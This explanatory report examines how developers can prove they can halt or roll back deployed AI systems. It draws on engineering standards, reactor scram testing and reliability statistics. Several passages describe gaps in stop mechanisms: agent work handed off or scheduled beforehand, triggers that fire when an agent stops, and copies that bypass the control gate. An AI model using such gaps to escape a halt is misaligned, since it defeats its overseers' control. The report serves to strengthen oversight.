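# Demonstrating that a deployed AI system can be stopped or rolled back

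## What it takes to stop or roll back a deployed AI system

A company that says it can shut down a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system, one that people outside the laboratory already use and depend on, needs to show that it can do so before an emergency arises. Some developers have begun to publish figures. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, stated that the company behind ChatGPT can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. That figure covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, where its staff train and test models. For the service that the public uses, OpenAI points to a more centralised design and existing take-down tools, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), which gives no time for them. Governments want more than developers' assurances. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked in September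 2026 for recommendations on emergency shutoffs and for continuing independent checks that they work, as reported in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*.

A *stop function* is the people, software and hardware that together detect a need to stop a system, decide to stop it, and bring it to a halt. A fault in any of them can prevent the stop, so a demonstration has to cover all of them, not just the switch.

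### What has to stop

A model like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. An operator can copy these like any other data. To serve many users at once, a developer loads copies onto a large number of servers, and software passes each request to a free one. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes, there is no single plug to pull, because switching off one server leaves the others running.

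A practical way to stop a deployed model is to check every request before the model answers it. OpenAI built Control Room this way, as *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (ETV Bharat, 2026) describes. Each research job registers with a central service and attaches the identifier it receives to every request. Before the inference engine (the software that runs the model on its chips) produces any output, it checks with the central service that the job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring program marks the job as stopped, the service denies permission and the output ends. If the central service itself fails, the engines reject requests until it returns, according to 凤凰网. This method can't stop a copy of the model that answers requests without checking with the central service.

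Some copies of a model run in the data centres of cloud providers, which sell access to models that other firms developed, as Google does with Claude on its Vertex AI platform. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, says that such a host should be able to slow down access, suspend a customer, retire a model version and, in catastrophic conditions, terminate the platform. Where the host holds those controls, a developer needs the host's cooperation to halt its model everywhere, and a test confined to the developer's own servers would not test that cooperation. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents after release, therefore urges developers to take care with partners that have access to the weights.

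Halting a model also breaks the products that customers have built on it. A bank or a hospital supplier, for example, connects its software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests in and output back. The developer can see the customer's account but often knows little about the people using the customer's product. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a halt could disrupt workflows overnight. It may also be unclear who should order the stop when a model sits inside another firm's software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* leaves open whether that is the vendor or the customer's head of IT.

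Agents are the hardest systems to stop or roll back. An agent is a model coupled to software that lets it act, for instance by running code, sending email or moving money. The legal scholar Oren Perez, in *The Law of Stop* (2026), separates the model from the program that runs it. When a model "sends an email", it only produces a request, and a conventional program that holds the mail account's credentials (the passwords and digital keys) sends the email. An operator can therefore intervene by refusing the model's output or by taking away the program's credentials. Perez relies on controlling the program, because conventional measures such as closing an account or cutting a connection work on it whatever the model produces. The distinction matters in practice because stopping a job in Control Room ends the model's output but leaves the job's own code running.

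Neither measure stops work that the agent has already handed on. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the agent may have delegated a task to another agent, scheduled an action for later or launched a program that runs by itself. Stopping the agent can also trigger a task that is set to start when a regular signal from the agent ceases, so the operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. The paper also recommends that an independent verifier confirm that the related work has ended. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an agent sends a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent does not stop the payment, so someone still has to find out whether the money has gone.

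All of this assumes that the developer, or a partner with obligations to it, runs the copies. That assumption fails when a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines, without sending requests through the developer's gate or needing an account that the developer could close. Removing the file from the developer's website prevents new downloads from that site but leaves every existing copy working. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their proposal because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for them. A remote switch inside the software does not help much either. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that, for local devices generally, such a switch needs a connection from outside and a user who does not disable it. A hosted model is in the same position if its weights are leaked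 or stolen. A developer that claims it can shut down an open-weight model can therefore, at most, shut down its own service.

### Four acts that people call "stopping"

People use "shut it down" to mean at least four different things, and proof that a company can do one of them is weak evidence that it can do the others.

The narrowest kind of stop ends one agent's task, and several firms sell tools for this. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers one that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account in an emergency. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) announces another that leaves a customer's other agents running. Both descriptions come from the vendors and include no test results. Stopping a single agent requires knowing which requests and credentials belong to it, so security specialists advise giving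 each agent its own identity. If an agent works under an employee's login, the operator cannot revoke its access without locking the employee out as well.

An operator can close one user's account or block a group of accounts while the model keeps serving everyone else, but only if it can identify which users to cut off. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers and leave its other models available.

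An order to cut off some users led to a halt of the model everywhere. This is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from a very large number of users. But the withdrawal was orderly and followed a government's instruction, which is an easier test than stopping a model while it is doing damage.

Unlike all of these, *rollback* keeps a service available to users by replacing the running version of a system with an earlier one. The operator must have kept that earlier version in working order, and it must not share the fault. O'Brien and colleagues provide for withdrawing several versions at once when nobody knows whether the previous one is sound.

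The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, treats these actions separately. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop inference (the running of the model), terminate user access, suspend a particular account and shut the technology down. Rolling back to an earlier version appears only in a separate list of graduated measures that the responsible official would have to consider requiring.

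### Stop time and available time

A stop that comes after the harm is of little use, so any proof has to involve a clock. The *stop time* runs from the first detectable sign of danger until the system has reached a safe state, one in which it no longer causes the harm in question. The *available time* runs from the same first sign to the harm itself, supposing that nobody intervenes. The stop time has three parts, and their sum must be the smaller quantity:

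detection time + decision time + execution time < available time

Detection lasts until a person or a monitor notices the sign. Decision lasts until an automatic rule or someone with the authority orders the stop. Execution lasts from that order until the system reaches the safe state.

OpenAI's 35 seconds cover only execution, since the clock starts when Control Room receives the instruction. The delay arises because the system stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI allows about fifty times as long for the decision, expecting staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Staff can miss this limit. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they took around two and a half hours to shut down a research run in September 2026, although a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

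Perez describes a case without AI that illustrates the same point. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. An inspection of the button would have found nothing wrong, because the delay came from the people, who are as much a part of the stop function as the wiring.

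Public timelines rarely separate the time spent deciding to withdraw a system from the time spent withdrawing it. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and users lost access to Fable at about 10 pm, a little over four and a half hours later. But a source at the company told Axios that officials had already telephoned at 1 pm and demanded removal within 90 minutes, and the two sides argued in between. The timeline doesn't show how much of the evening went into argument and how much into engineering, so the four and a half hours is not a reliable measure of Anthropic's execution time.

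The time available to stop a system depends on the harm. An agent with permission to delete files can delete them in seconds, whereas a propaganda campaign run through many accounts may take weeks to have an effect. A stop time of half an hour would be ample for the campaign but far too long for the deletion. A demonstration that a system can be stopped therefore needs to specify the harm to be prevented as well as the stop time.

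### When "off" is safe and when it is not

A kettle's *safe state* is off, but switching off the engine of a car at speed on a motorway is dangerous because the driver loses the power assistance for steering and brakes. The car's safe state is stationary on the hard shoulder, and the engine has to keep running until it gets there. Perez finds the same problem in chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order.

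Some AI systems, such as a chatbot that drafts letters, can safely be switched off at any moment. Others cannot. Emergency calls still have to be routed if the model that helps to route them stops, and an agent that halts midway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both of them wrong. Where a service has to continue, the operator needs a *fallback*: an older model, a simpler system or a human procedure that takes over. *Safe AI Evaluation* requires the replacement to take over before the agent stops. The stop time then includes the handover, so a test that measures only how quickly the model stops responding will understate it.

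### The signed plan and the timed drill

Suppose the owner of an office building wants to show that everyone can get out in a fire. The owner could produce an evacuation plan that names the exits and wardens and carries the safety manager's signature. This is *process evidence*, a record that people carried out prescribed activities such as reviews, plans and audits. Or the owner could produce the record of a drill in which 400 people left the building in under four minutes on a Tuesday morning, with one staircase closed. This is *demonstrated capability*, a measured result showing that people did something within a stated time and under stated conditions.

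Plans and drills can both mislead. People can approve a shutdown plan that relies on a mechanism that no longer works. A drill shows only what happened on the day it was run, and the staff may have known it was coming. But a plan can cover situations too risky to rehearse.

For a deployed model, process evidence would include a written shutdown procedure, a list of the people authorized to use it, and an auditor's report confirming that both exist. Evidence of demonstrated capability would be a log of an actual halt, showing the times of the alert, the order, and when the last copy stopped responding, along with a check on what the agents had left running. OpenAI's 35-second figure is a claim about capability, and an outsider who wanted to rely on it would ask for the logs of the underlying trials.

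There are four main views on what evidence should count as proof that a deployed AI system can be stopped or rolled back. The first, from safety engineering, is that someone must have stopped the system repeatedly and timed each stop against the time available. The second is that certification should cover the organisation and how it develops and runs its systems, because no set of tests can cover every emergency. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, serve this purpose. Third, advocates of the safety case want a structured argument, backed by both kinds of evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Finally, some writers on AI incidents think a full stop is the wrong thing to prove, because operators will far more often need to restrict a system or switch its users to a fallback than turn it off.

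## The view that a stop must be measured against a time limit

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that protects people when something else goes wrong, such as a valve that cuts the fuel to an overheating furnace. Its practitioners treat a stop as a function of the product and work out two numbers for it before the equipment enters service. One is a deadline, which depends on how fast the harm would occur. The other is the probability that the stop fails, or comes too late, when someone needs it. They keep testing the equipment for as long as it is in service.

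The parent standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). BSI's *Functional safety* (2017), the British text of IEC 61511, applies the same approach to refineries and chemical plants, and ISO 26262 applies it to road vehicles. Factory machinery has further standards. Nobody wrote any of these for language models, but the argument for borrowing from them is that a measured claim can turn out to be false. If a developer states that it can halt its model within 35 seconds of the order, at least 99 times in 100, a bad series of tests will refute it. The same results would not refute a statement that the developer maintains a shutdown procedure.

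### Where the deadline comes from

In a chemical plant, the deadline is the *process safety time*, which is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of plant operators, takes this definition from IEC 61508. It adds in a note that the safety system should respond quickly enough in the worst case. The engineer therefore has to compare the slowest plausible response, rather than the average one, with the fastest plausible accident.

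Suppose a cooling pump fails and a vessel will burst ten minutes later, so the process safety time is ten minutes. The pressure takes four minutes to reach the level that trips the shutdown system, which leaves six minutes for the sensor, the logic and the valve to act. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, separates these two periods and counts only the second as response time for the safety function. Available time, which starts at the first detectable sign of danger, is also shorter than the process safety time if the fault can't be detected at first. Operators who raise the trip level to avoid false alarms use up part of the six minutes, and a developer who makes an AI monitor less sensitive for the same reason also leaves less time to stop the system.

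Car makers work with the *fault-tolerant time interval*. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* gives the definition from the 2018 edition of ISO 26262: the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. Detection and reaction both have to fit inside it:

fault detection time + fault reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

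This inequality also determines how often a system must check itself, as Texas Instruments explains in a safety manual for one of its microcontrollers. A fault that appears just after a check goes undetected until the next one. If the time limit is 100 milliseconds and the reaction takes 30, the system must check itself at least every 70 milliseconds. A check every 200 milliseconds would be inadequate, however reliable it was. By the same reasoning, a monitor that reviews an AI agent's logs once an hour has a worst-case detection time of at least an hour. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* matches the car industry's terms with those of IEC 61508 and calls it unfortunate that the standards did not settle on one set.

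Setting the deadline takes more judgement than the inequality suggests. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), car engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but they currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticizes ISO 26262 for requiring engineers to identify and divide up the interval with very little guidance on how to do it. Process engineers have similar trouble. A speaker on a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis said the definition of process safety time was only partially helpful for setting equipment requirements, and described a new term, "maximum equipment response time", that is meant to be more useful for this.

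If engineers find it hard to estimate the time before damage occurs for pressure vessels and steering motors, whose behaviour they can calculate from physics, it will be harder for an AI agent. The time between an agent's first suspicious command and the damage depends on its task, its permissions and how fast it works. A supporter of measured stops can reply that the definition already accounts for uncertainty by specifying the *minimum* time, so an unsure developer should assume the shortest plausible one. A written estimate also gives critics something to dispute.

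Stop times also get longer as valves foul and sensors slow down. *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden's briefing note for instrument engineers, therefore recommends a design response time that still fits within the process safety time at the end of the equipment's service life, and warns that the increase need not be linear. Software can slow down as its load grows, so a figure such as OpenAI's 35 seconds may not hold at next year's volume of requests.

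### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes the power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes and removes it once the machine has come to rest. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine under power, but leaves the power on afterwards. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies these categories to a robot arm, which stays on its planned path as it slows in a category 2 stop.

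Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that the designer chooses among the stop categories based on a risk assessment. A heavy spindle may coast for a long time without power, while a powered brake can bring it to rest in seconds, so cutting the power is not always the safest choice. Category 2 is for ordinary operation, such as a change of operating mode. The sensor manufacturer wenglor, in *Stop Category*, rules it out for shutdown when there is danger.

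The scheme carries over to AI agents fairly well. Refusing all further model output, as OpenAI's Control Room does, resembles category 0. Letting an agent finish or reverse a database change before revoking its credentials resembles category 1. Pausing an agent with its credentials intact resembles category 2. This makes the agent easier for staff to inspect, but it can still act if the pause fails. These stops take different amounts of time and leave the system in different states, so a developer who publishes a stop time should state which kind it timed.

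### Turning a stop time into a distance

Machine guarding shows how engineers use a measured stop time. Many factory machines have a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one. The designer has to place it far enough from the blade that a person walking through it cannot reach the blade before it stops. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 gave the minimum distance *S* as:

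S = K·T + C

*K* is the person's approach speed, *T* is the time the whole system needs to respond, and *C* is an allowance for how far a hand can get through the beams before the curtain detects it. For someone walking, *K* is 1,600 millimetres per second. If the measured *T* is 0.5 seconds, the curtain must stand 800 millimetres (1,600 × 0.5) plus *C* from the hazard.

The formula can also be used to calculate the required stopping time from the available distance. If the factory has room for only 600 millimetres plus *C*, the machine must stop in 600 ÷ 1,600 = 0.375 seconds, and the designer needs a better brake. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, requires a design change when the calculated distance does not fit. Moving the curtain outward adds to the available time, so that time is partly a design choice. An AI developer can likewise give staff an extra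 hour by holding an agent's payments for an hour before releasing them.

Under the standard, a designer may calculate *T* by adding the response time of the controls, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. A designer who measures *T* instead should use the highest of ten measurements, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. By that rule, the slowest halt in the logs of OpenAI's trials would be the figure to use.

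The 2024 edition, which SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) dates to 21 November of that year, changed the formula to:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

A new term, D<sub>DS</sub>, the "reaching distance", replaces *C*. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that designers now derive it from how far a person could reach over, through or under the beams. *Z* is an extra margin for factors such as measurement error and brakes that lose torque. The approach speeds are 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for arms, although a designer may use 1,600 for arms too if the distance comes to more than 500 millimetres. In the worked example, the distance is therefore still 800 millimetres plus D<sub>DS</sub> and *Z*.

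ISO also renamed *T* from "overall system stopping performance" to "overall system response time", which ends when the machine achieves the intended reduction in risk. According to a note, hazardous parts may still be moving at that moment, so a machine can, in effect, reach its safe state before it is off.

For machines that move about, the designer also adds the distance the hazard travels towards the person while the system responds. That distance depends on the machine's starting speed, its braking and any acceleration before the controls react. A moving machine is the closer parallel to an AI agent, because the agent keeps working while staff discuss the alert.

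These distances rest on stated assumptions. ISO 13855 leaves out people who run, jump or fall, and it covers only those aged 14 or over. Within those limits, ISO can describe its approach speeds as time-tested. AI developers have no agreed figure, equivalent to *K*, for how fast an agent with given permissions can cause a given harm. Until they do, each developer has to supply its own figure and justify it.

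### Timing the rods of a reactor

Nuclear operators must show repeatedly that their emergency shutdown still works. In this shutdown, called a *scram*, control rods enter the reactor's core and absorb neutrons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model operating rules that plants use to draw up their own. Its model rules for Westinghouse reactors, whose rods drop when the current to their grippers stops, require operators to time every rod. The model limit is 2.2 seconds from when the gripper's voltage begins to decay until the rod enters the damper at the end of its fall.

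Operators run this test with the coolant at 500°F or more and all the coolant pumps on, so that the rod falls under realistic conditions. They repeat it each time they have removed the reactor head, before the reactor sustains a chain reaction again. Between these tests, every 92 days, they take each rod that is not fully inserted and move it at least ten steps to check that it has not stuck. Plants may substitute their own figures. One plant's rules, on file with the NRC, set the limit at 2.4 seconds and do not allow the reactor to start up until any slow rod meets it.

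General Electric's boiling-water reactors drive their rods in with hydraulic pressure, and operators test a sample of the rods while the plant is running. Under the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) and the accompanying explanation, operators test at least 10% of the rods in each round and choose different rods each time. If more than 7.5% of the sample is slow, they test more rods until the share falls to 7.5% or the number of slow rods in the core exceeds the plant's limit. If the number exceeds that limit, they have 12 hours to shut the reactor down. A rod that takes more than seven seconds counts as inoperable, and operators insert and disarm it.

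The limits come from the accident analysis. NRC staff set them tighter than the times assumed in that analysis, which leaves enough margin for about 7% of the rods to be slow during an actual shutdown while one rod is stuck and another fails to insert.

The rules also cover how a test result can become out of date. If maintenance could have changed a rod's insertion time, operators must retest that rod before relying on it. A pressurised accumulator helps to drive each rod, and the NRC warns that a faulty accumulator may invalidate the rod's earlier timings. A missed test normally counts as a failed one, although operators may exceed the test interval by 25% and have a limited grace period when they discover that they missed a test.

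The model interval between samples is 200 days of operation at power, up from 120 in the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2004). The NRC justifies the longer interval by operating experience, which shows that scram times change little between refuellings, and because operators check other parts of the system more often. This reasoning depends on the rods staying the same between tests.

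Rod timing, like OpenAI's 35 seconds, measures only how long a stop takes once it has been triggered. The NRC requires separate tests of the sensors and logic that trigger a scram, and these overlap with the rod tests so that together they cover the whole function. A developer could use a similar method by halting a different tenth of its servers in each round, and by running other tests that start with a monitor's alert and end with the same halt.

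### How likely the stop is to fail

A stop must be reliable as well as fast. IEC 61508 calls each occasion when a safety function is needed a *demand*. For functions that face no more than one demand a year, it measures reliability by the average probability of failure on demand, or PFDavg. It divides this scale into four *safety integrity levels*: 0.01 to 0.1 at level 1, 0.001 to 0.01 at level 2, 0.0001 to 0.001 at level 3, and 0.00001 to 0.0001 at level 4. For functions needed more often, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead, and this measure would apply to a developer that halts jobs every week.

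A rarely used stop can break without anyone noticing. A valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working one until someone tries to close it. Engineers therefore run periodic *proof tests* to reveal such hidden faults. How often they run these tests directly affects the probability of failure.

Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures per hour, and let *T* now stand for the number of hours between proof tests. Right after a successful test, the probability that the stop is broken is close to zero. It then grows by about λ with each hour and reaches roughly λT just before the next test. A demand may arrive at any point in the interval, so the average is half of that:

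PFDavg ≈ λT/2

A stop with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour has a hidden failure about once every 57 years. If the owner tests it every year, *T* is 8,760 hours and PFDavg is about 0.009, which is within level 2. If the owner tests the same equipment every five years instead, PFDavg rises to about 0.044 and the stop drops to level 1.

The simple formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and that repair is immediate. Suppose the yearly test misses one type of fault in ten, and those faults remain until the equipment is replaced after ten years. Nine-tenths of the failure rate contributes 0.9 × 0.0088, and the remaining tenth contributes 0.1 × 0.088, because its interval is ten times longer. The total is about 0.017, which is level 1 again. An AI developer runs the same risk if its drill confirms that the model's output has stopped but never checks for jobs that an agent left running.

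Software does not fit this calculation well. The rate λ describes hardware that wears out or breaks at random, while a software fault, once introduced, is always present and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore handles software mainly by prescribing development methods, which are stricter at higher levels, so even functional safety's own standard does not rely entirely on measurement.

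### How many successful tests support a claim

Testing can still put a limit on how often a stop fails, whatever the cause. Suppose that the true probability of failure is *p*. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean run of *n* tests is good evidence that the failure probability is below *p*, and statisticians express this as 95% confidence. Solving for *n* gives:

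n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 this comes to 298.1, so the developer needs 299 tests without a failure. For p = 0.001 it needs 2,995. The number of tests required grows quickly with the integrity level.

| To support a failure probability below | Upper limit of | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | level 1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | level 2 | 299 |
| 0.001 | level 3 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | level 4 | 29,956 |

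The numbers at the bottom of the table are unmanageable for most systems, which is one reason some engineers would rather certify the development process.

A few tests prove very little. One success rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, and ten successes rule out those above about 26%. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 was one success, so on this arithmetic alone it is compatible with a method that fails nine times in ten. A failure also raises the number of tests needed. A developer aiming for a failure probability of 0.01 that sees one failure needs 473 tests in total, with no others failing.

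A test should count as a success only if the stop met its deadline. The same mathematics then applies to stop times, so the slowest of 299 measured stops is, with 95% confidence, at least as slow as 99% of all stops would be. With only ten measured stops, that share falls to about 74% at the same confidence. Ten measurements are enough for a factory press because a good brake behaves much the same each time and the designer adds a tolerance. They would be weak evidence for an AI system whose halt depends on network traffic and on whether somebody answers the phone.

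These figures hold only if the tests are independent. A developer that triggers 299 halts in one evening on one group of servers has used the same network, settings and staff throughout. If a faulty setting would block the stop in another region, all 299 tests will miss it.

The tests must also resemble real emergencies, which may come at three in the morning, under heavy load, with part of the monitoring not working, but test managers tend to prefer a quiet weekday. A stop can pass unrealistic tests for years and then fail in use, as has happened in other industries.

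The third assumption is that the system tested is the same one that will have to stop. This is often false for deployed AI systems, though it holds reasonably well for control rods.

### When the system changes every week

A developer that updates its model or serving software every week and tests the stop once after each update would need almost six years to collect 299 successes. By then it would have tested 299 different systems once each. Unless there is reason to think the updates did not affect the stop, the developer has only one test as evidence for the current version.

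Software changes also introduce hidden faults, as wear does in hardware. Suppose that one weekly update in a thousand breaks the stop without anyone noticing, and that the developer runs a proof test once a year. Because a fault can stay hidden until the next test, the stop is out of action about 2.6% of the time on average, which would put it in level 1. If the developer tests every update before it reaches users, and the test is good enough to find the fault, that figure falls close to zero. It therefore makes sense to test software at each update rather than at the fixed intervals that suit ageing equipment. The NRC's rule about retesting after maintenance already follows that logic.

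Automation makes this practical for part of the stop function. At 35 seconds each, 299 halts take about three hours and 2,995 take a little over a day. A developer could run the shorter series on every weekly update, varying the region and load so that the tests are not all identical.

The developer could also reduce how much it has to retest. After work on control rods, the NRC requires new timings only for the rods that the work could have affected. Similarly, a gate outside the model, which withholds permission whatever the model produces, should behave the same way when the developer swaps one set of weights for another. Earlier test results can then carry over, provided that the gate's code, its settings and the load are unchanged. The gate is part of the serving software, so the count of tests has to start again when that software is updated.

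Less of the evidence about detection carries over to a new model. A monitor that recognised dangerous behaviour in the last model may miss the same behaviour in the new one, which may go about it differently. The time limit can also shorten, because a faster agent leaves less time between the first sign and the harm, so a stop time that was adequate for the old model may be too long for the new one.

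The human part of the stop function is the slowest to test, because a developer cannot call out its on-call staff 299 times a week. If it runs one realistic, unannounced drill a month for ten months and all ten succeed, it can rule out failure probabilities above about 26% for the people involved, assuming that the team and its procedures have stayed the same. Where a stop needs a human decision, the developer cannot claim a lower limit for the whole chain, even after thousands of successful tests of the gate. To support a stronger claim, it can run more drills or let an automatic rule order the stop when the deadline is short.

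## The view that the development process should be certified

Some systems would need more tests to support a reliability claim than any company could run. Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers took over the control of passenger aircraft. They decided to judge software mainly by how it was developed: whether its developers wrote down what it had to do, had someone else check the work, and tested every requirement. Management-system standards extend this idea from a single program to a whole organisation.

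Supporters point out that software fails through design errors rather than wear. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that applying the statistics of random hardware failure to software gives engineers too much confidence in it. They would rather use disciplined development and mathematical proof to find the errors before the software enters service. Tudor's company makes a tool for such proofs.

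### A billion hours without a failure

US guidance suggests a probability of about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour for any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) explains this figure using an example fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 such failures. To expect none of them in the life of the fleet, engineers have to keep the probability of each below about one in a billion per flight hour.

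Testing software against that target would take about a billion hours without a failure:

10⁹ hours ÷ 8,760 hours per year ≈ 114,000 years

For 95% confidence, it would take about three times as long.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. The first failure would take an average of 114,155 years to appear with ten copies running side by side, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

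AI developers run thousands of copies of a model at once, and 100,000 copies would accumulate a billion hours of operation in about 14 months. But as Daniels and Tudor point out, running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. They describe a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th use, so every earlier test succeeds.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

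The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An AI developer with two ways to halt a model should not assume independence either. If each fails one time in a hundred, both will fail together one time in ten thousand only if their failures are independent. A shared network or a shared mistake in the requirements could disable both.

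Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a wider range of evidence, including arguments from good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence reached its limits as the requirements became stricter. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these were still weaker than some applications needed, often by several orders of magnitude.

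Neither paper recommended process certification as the solution. Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the reliability requirement or giving up on measuring reliability experimentally, and found neither appealing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that others were citing their earlier paper to defend aviation's rules, arguing that regulators were right to certify without a demonstration of 10⁻⁹ because nobody could provide one. They opposed this "retreat into compliance-based schemes". They thought society could refuse to deploy a system whose required reliability can't be demonstrated, deploy it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding target.

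### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, the current guidelines for airborne software, dates from 2011 and made few changes to the core of its predecessor, DO-178B. LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* describes how engineers first determine how serious each possible failure would be for the aircraft, then use that severity to set the level of rigour for the software. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety.

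The developer then has to meet a list of objectives. Rushby counts 66 of them for Level A in DO-178B, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. For some objectives, someone independent of the development team must check the work. The developer can choose its own methods, but it must produce plans, requirements and designs, keep control of every version, and trace each requirement to the code and the tests.

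Under these rules, if the requirements include a stop, the developer has to show which code carries it out and which tests that code passed. A signed shutdown procedure would not be enough. Testers derive the tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code they exercise, known as *structural coverage*. Level A requires a demanding form, *modified condition/decision coverage*, in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

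Suppose an AI developer requires its software to halt a job if a monitor has flagged the job and the job can spend money, or if a supervisor orders a halt. Three conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Monitor has flagged the job | Job can spend money | Supervisor orders a halt | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | halt |
| 2 | no | yes | no | continue |
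| 3 | yes | no | no | continue |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | halt |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the monitor's flag, tests 1 and 3 only in the access to money, and tests 3 and 4 only in the supervisor's order. Rushby notes that, besides checking the code thoroughly, this kind of testing forces developers to write detailed requirements, since tests based on vague ones would miss some branches of the code. It also exposes code that no input can reach.

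Passing these tests shows that the program meets its requirements. Engineers also have to show, under separate guidelines, that the aircraft as a whole responds correctly and in time. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft or engines, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems. In one incident, false signals from a thrust reverser caused the wing slats to retract during take-off. An AI developer following the same approach would test the code of its stop gate, then time how long the whole service takes to halt, including its agents and the copies that cloud providers host.

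Meeting DO-178C does not guarantee any particular failure rate. Daniels and Tudor report that the standard includes a warning against assigning a failure rate to software based on its level.

### From a program to an organisation

Management-system certification is further removed from the product. ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, covers how an organisation sets objectives, assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 takes a similar approach to managing AI. Auditors can't examine everything, so they take samples. At an AI developer, an auditor might read the shutdown procedure and the records of three incidents, and interview two of the people on call. The auditor could find all of this in order without anyone halting a model during the audit.

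Certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. They carry out the initial audit in two stages, return at least once a year, and audit the organisation for renewal every three years. Certifiers of products, processes or services follow ISO/IEC 17065 and check the product itself against stated requirements, for instance by testing or inspecting it. A certification scheme for hosted AI models under ISO/IEC 17065 could therefore require someone to halt the service and measure how long the halt takes.

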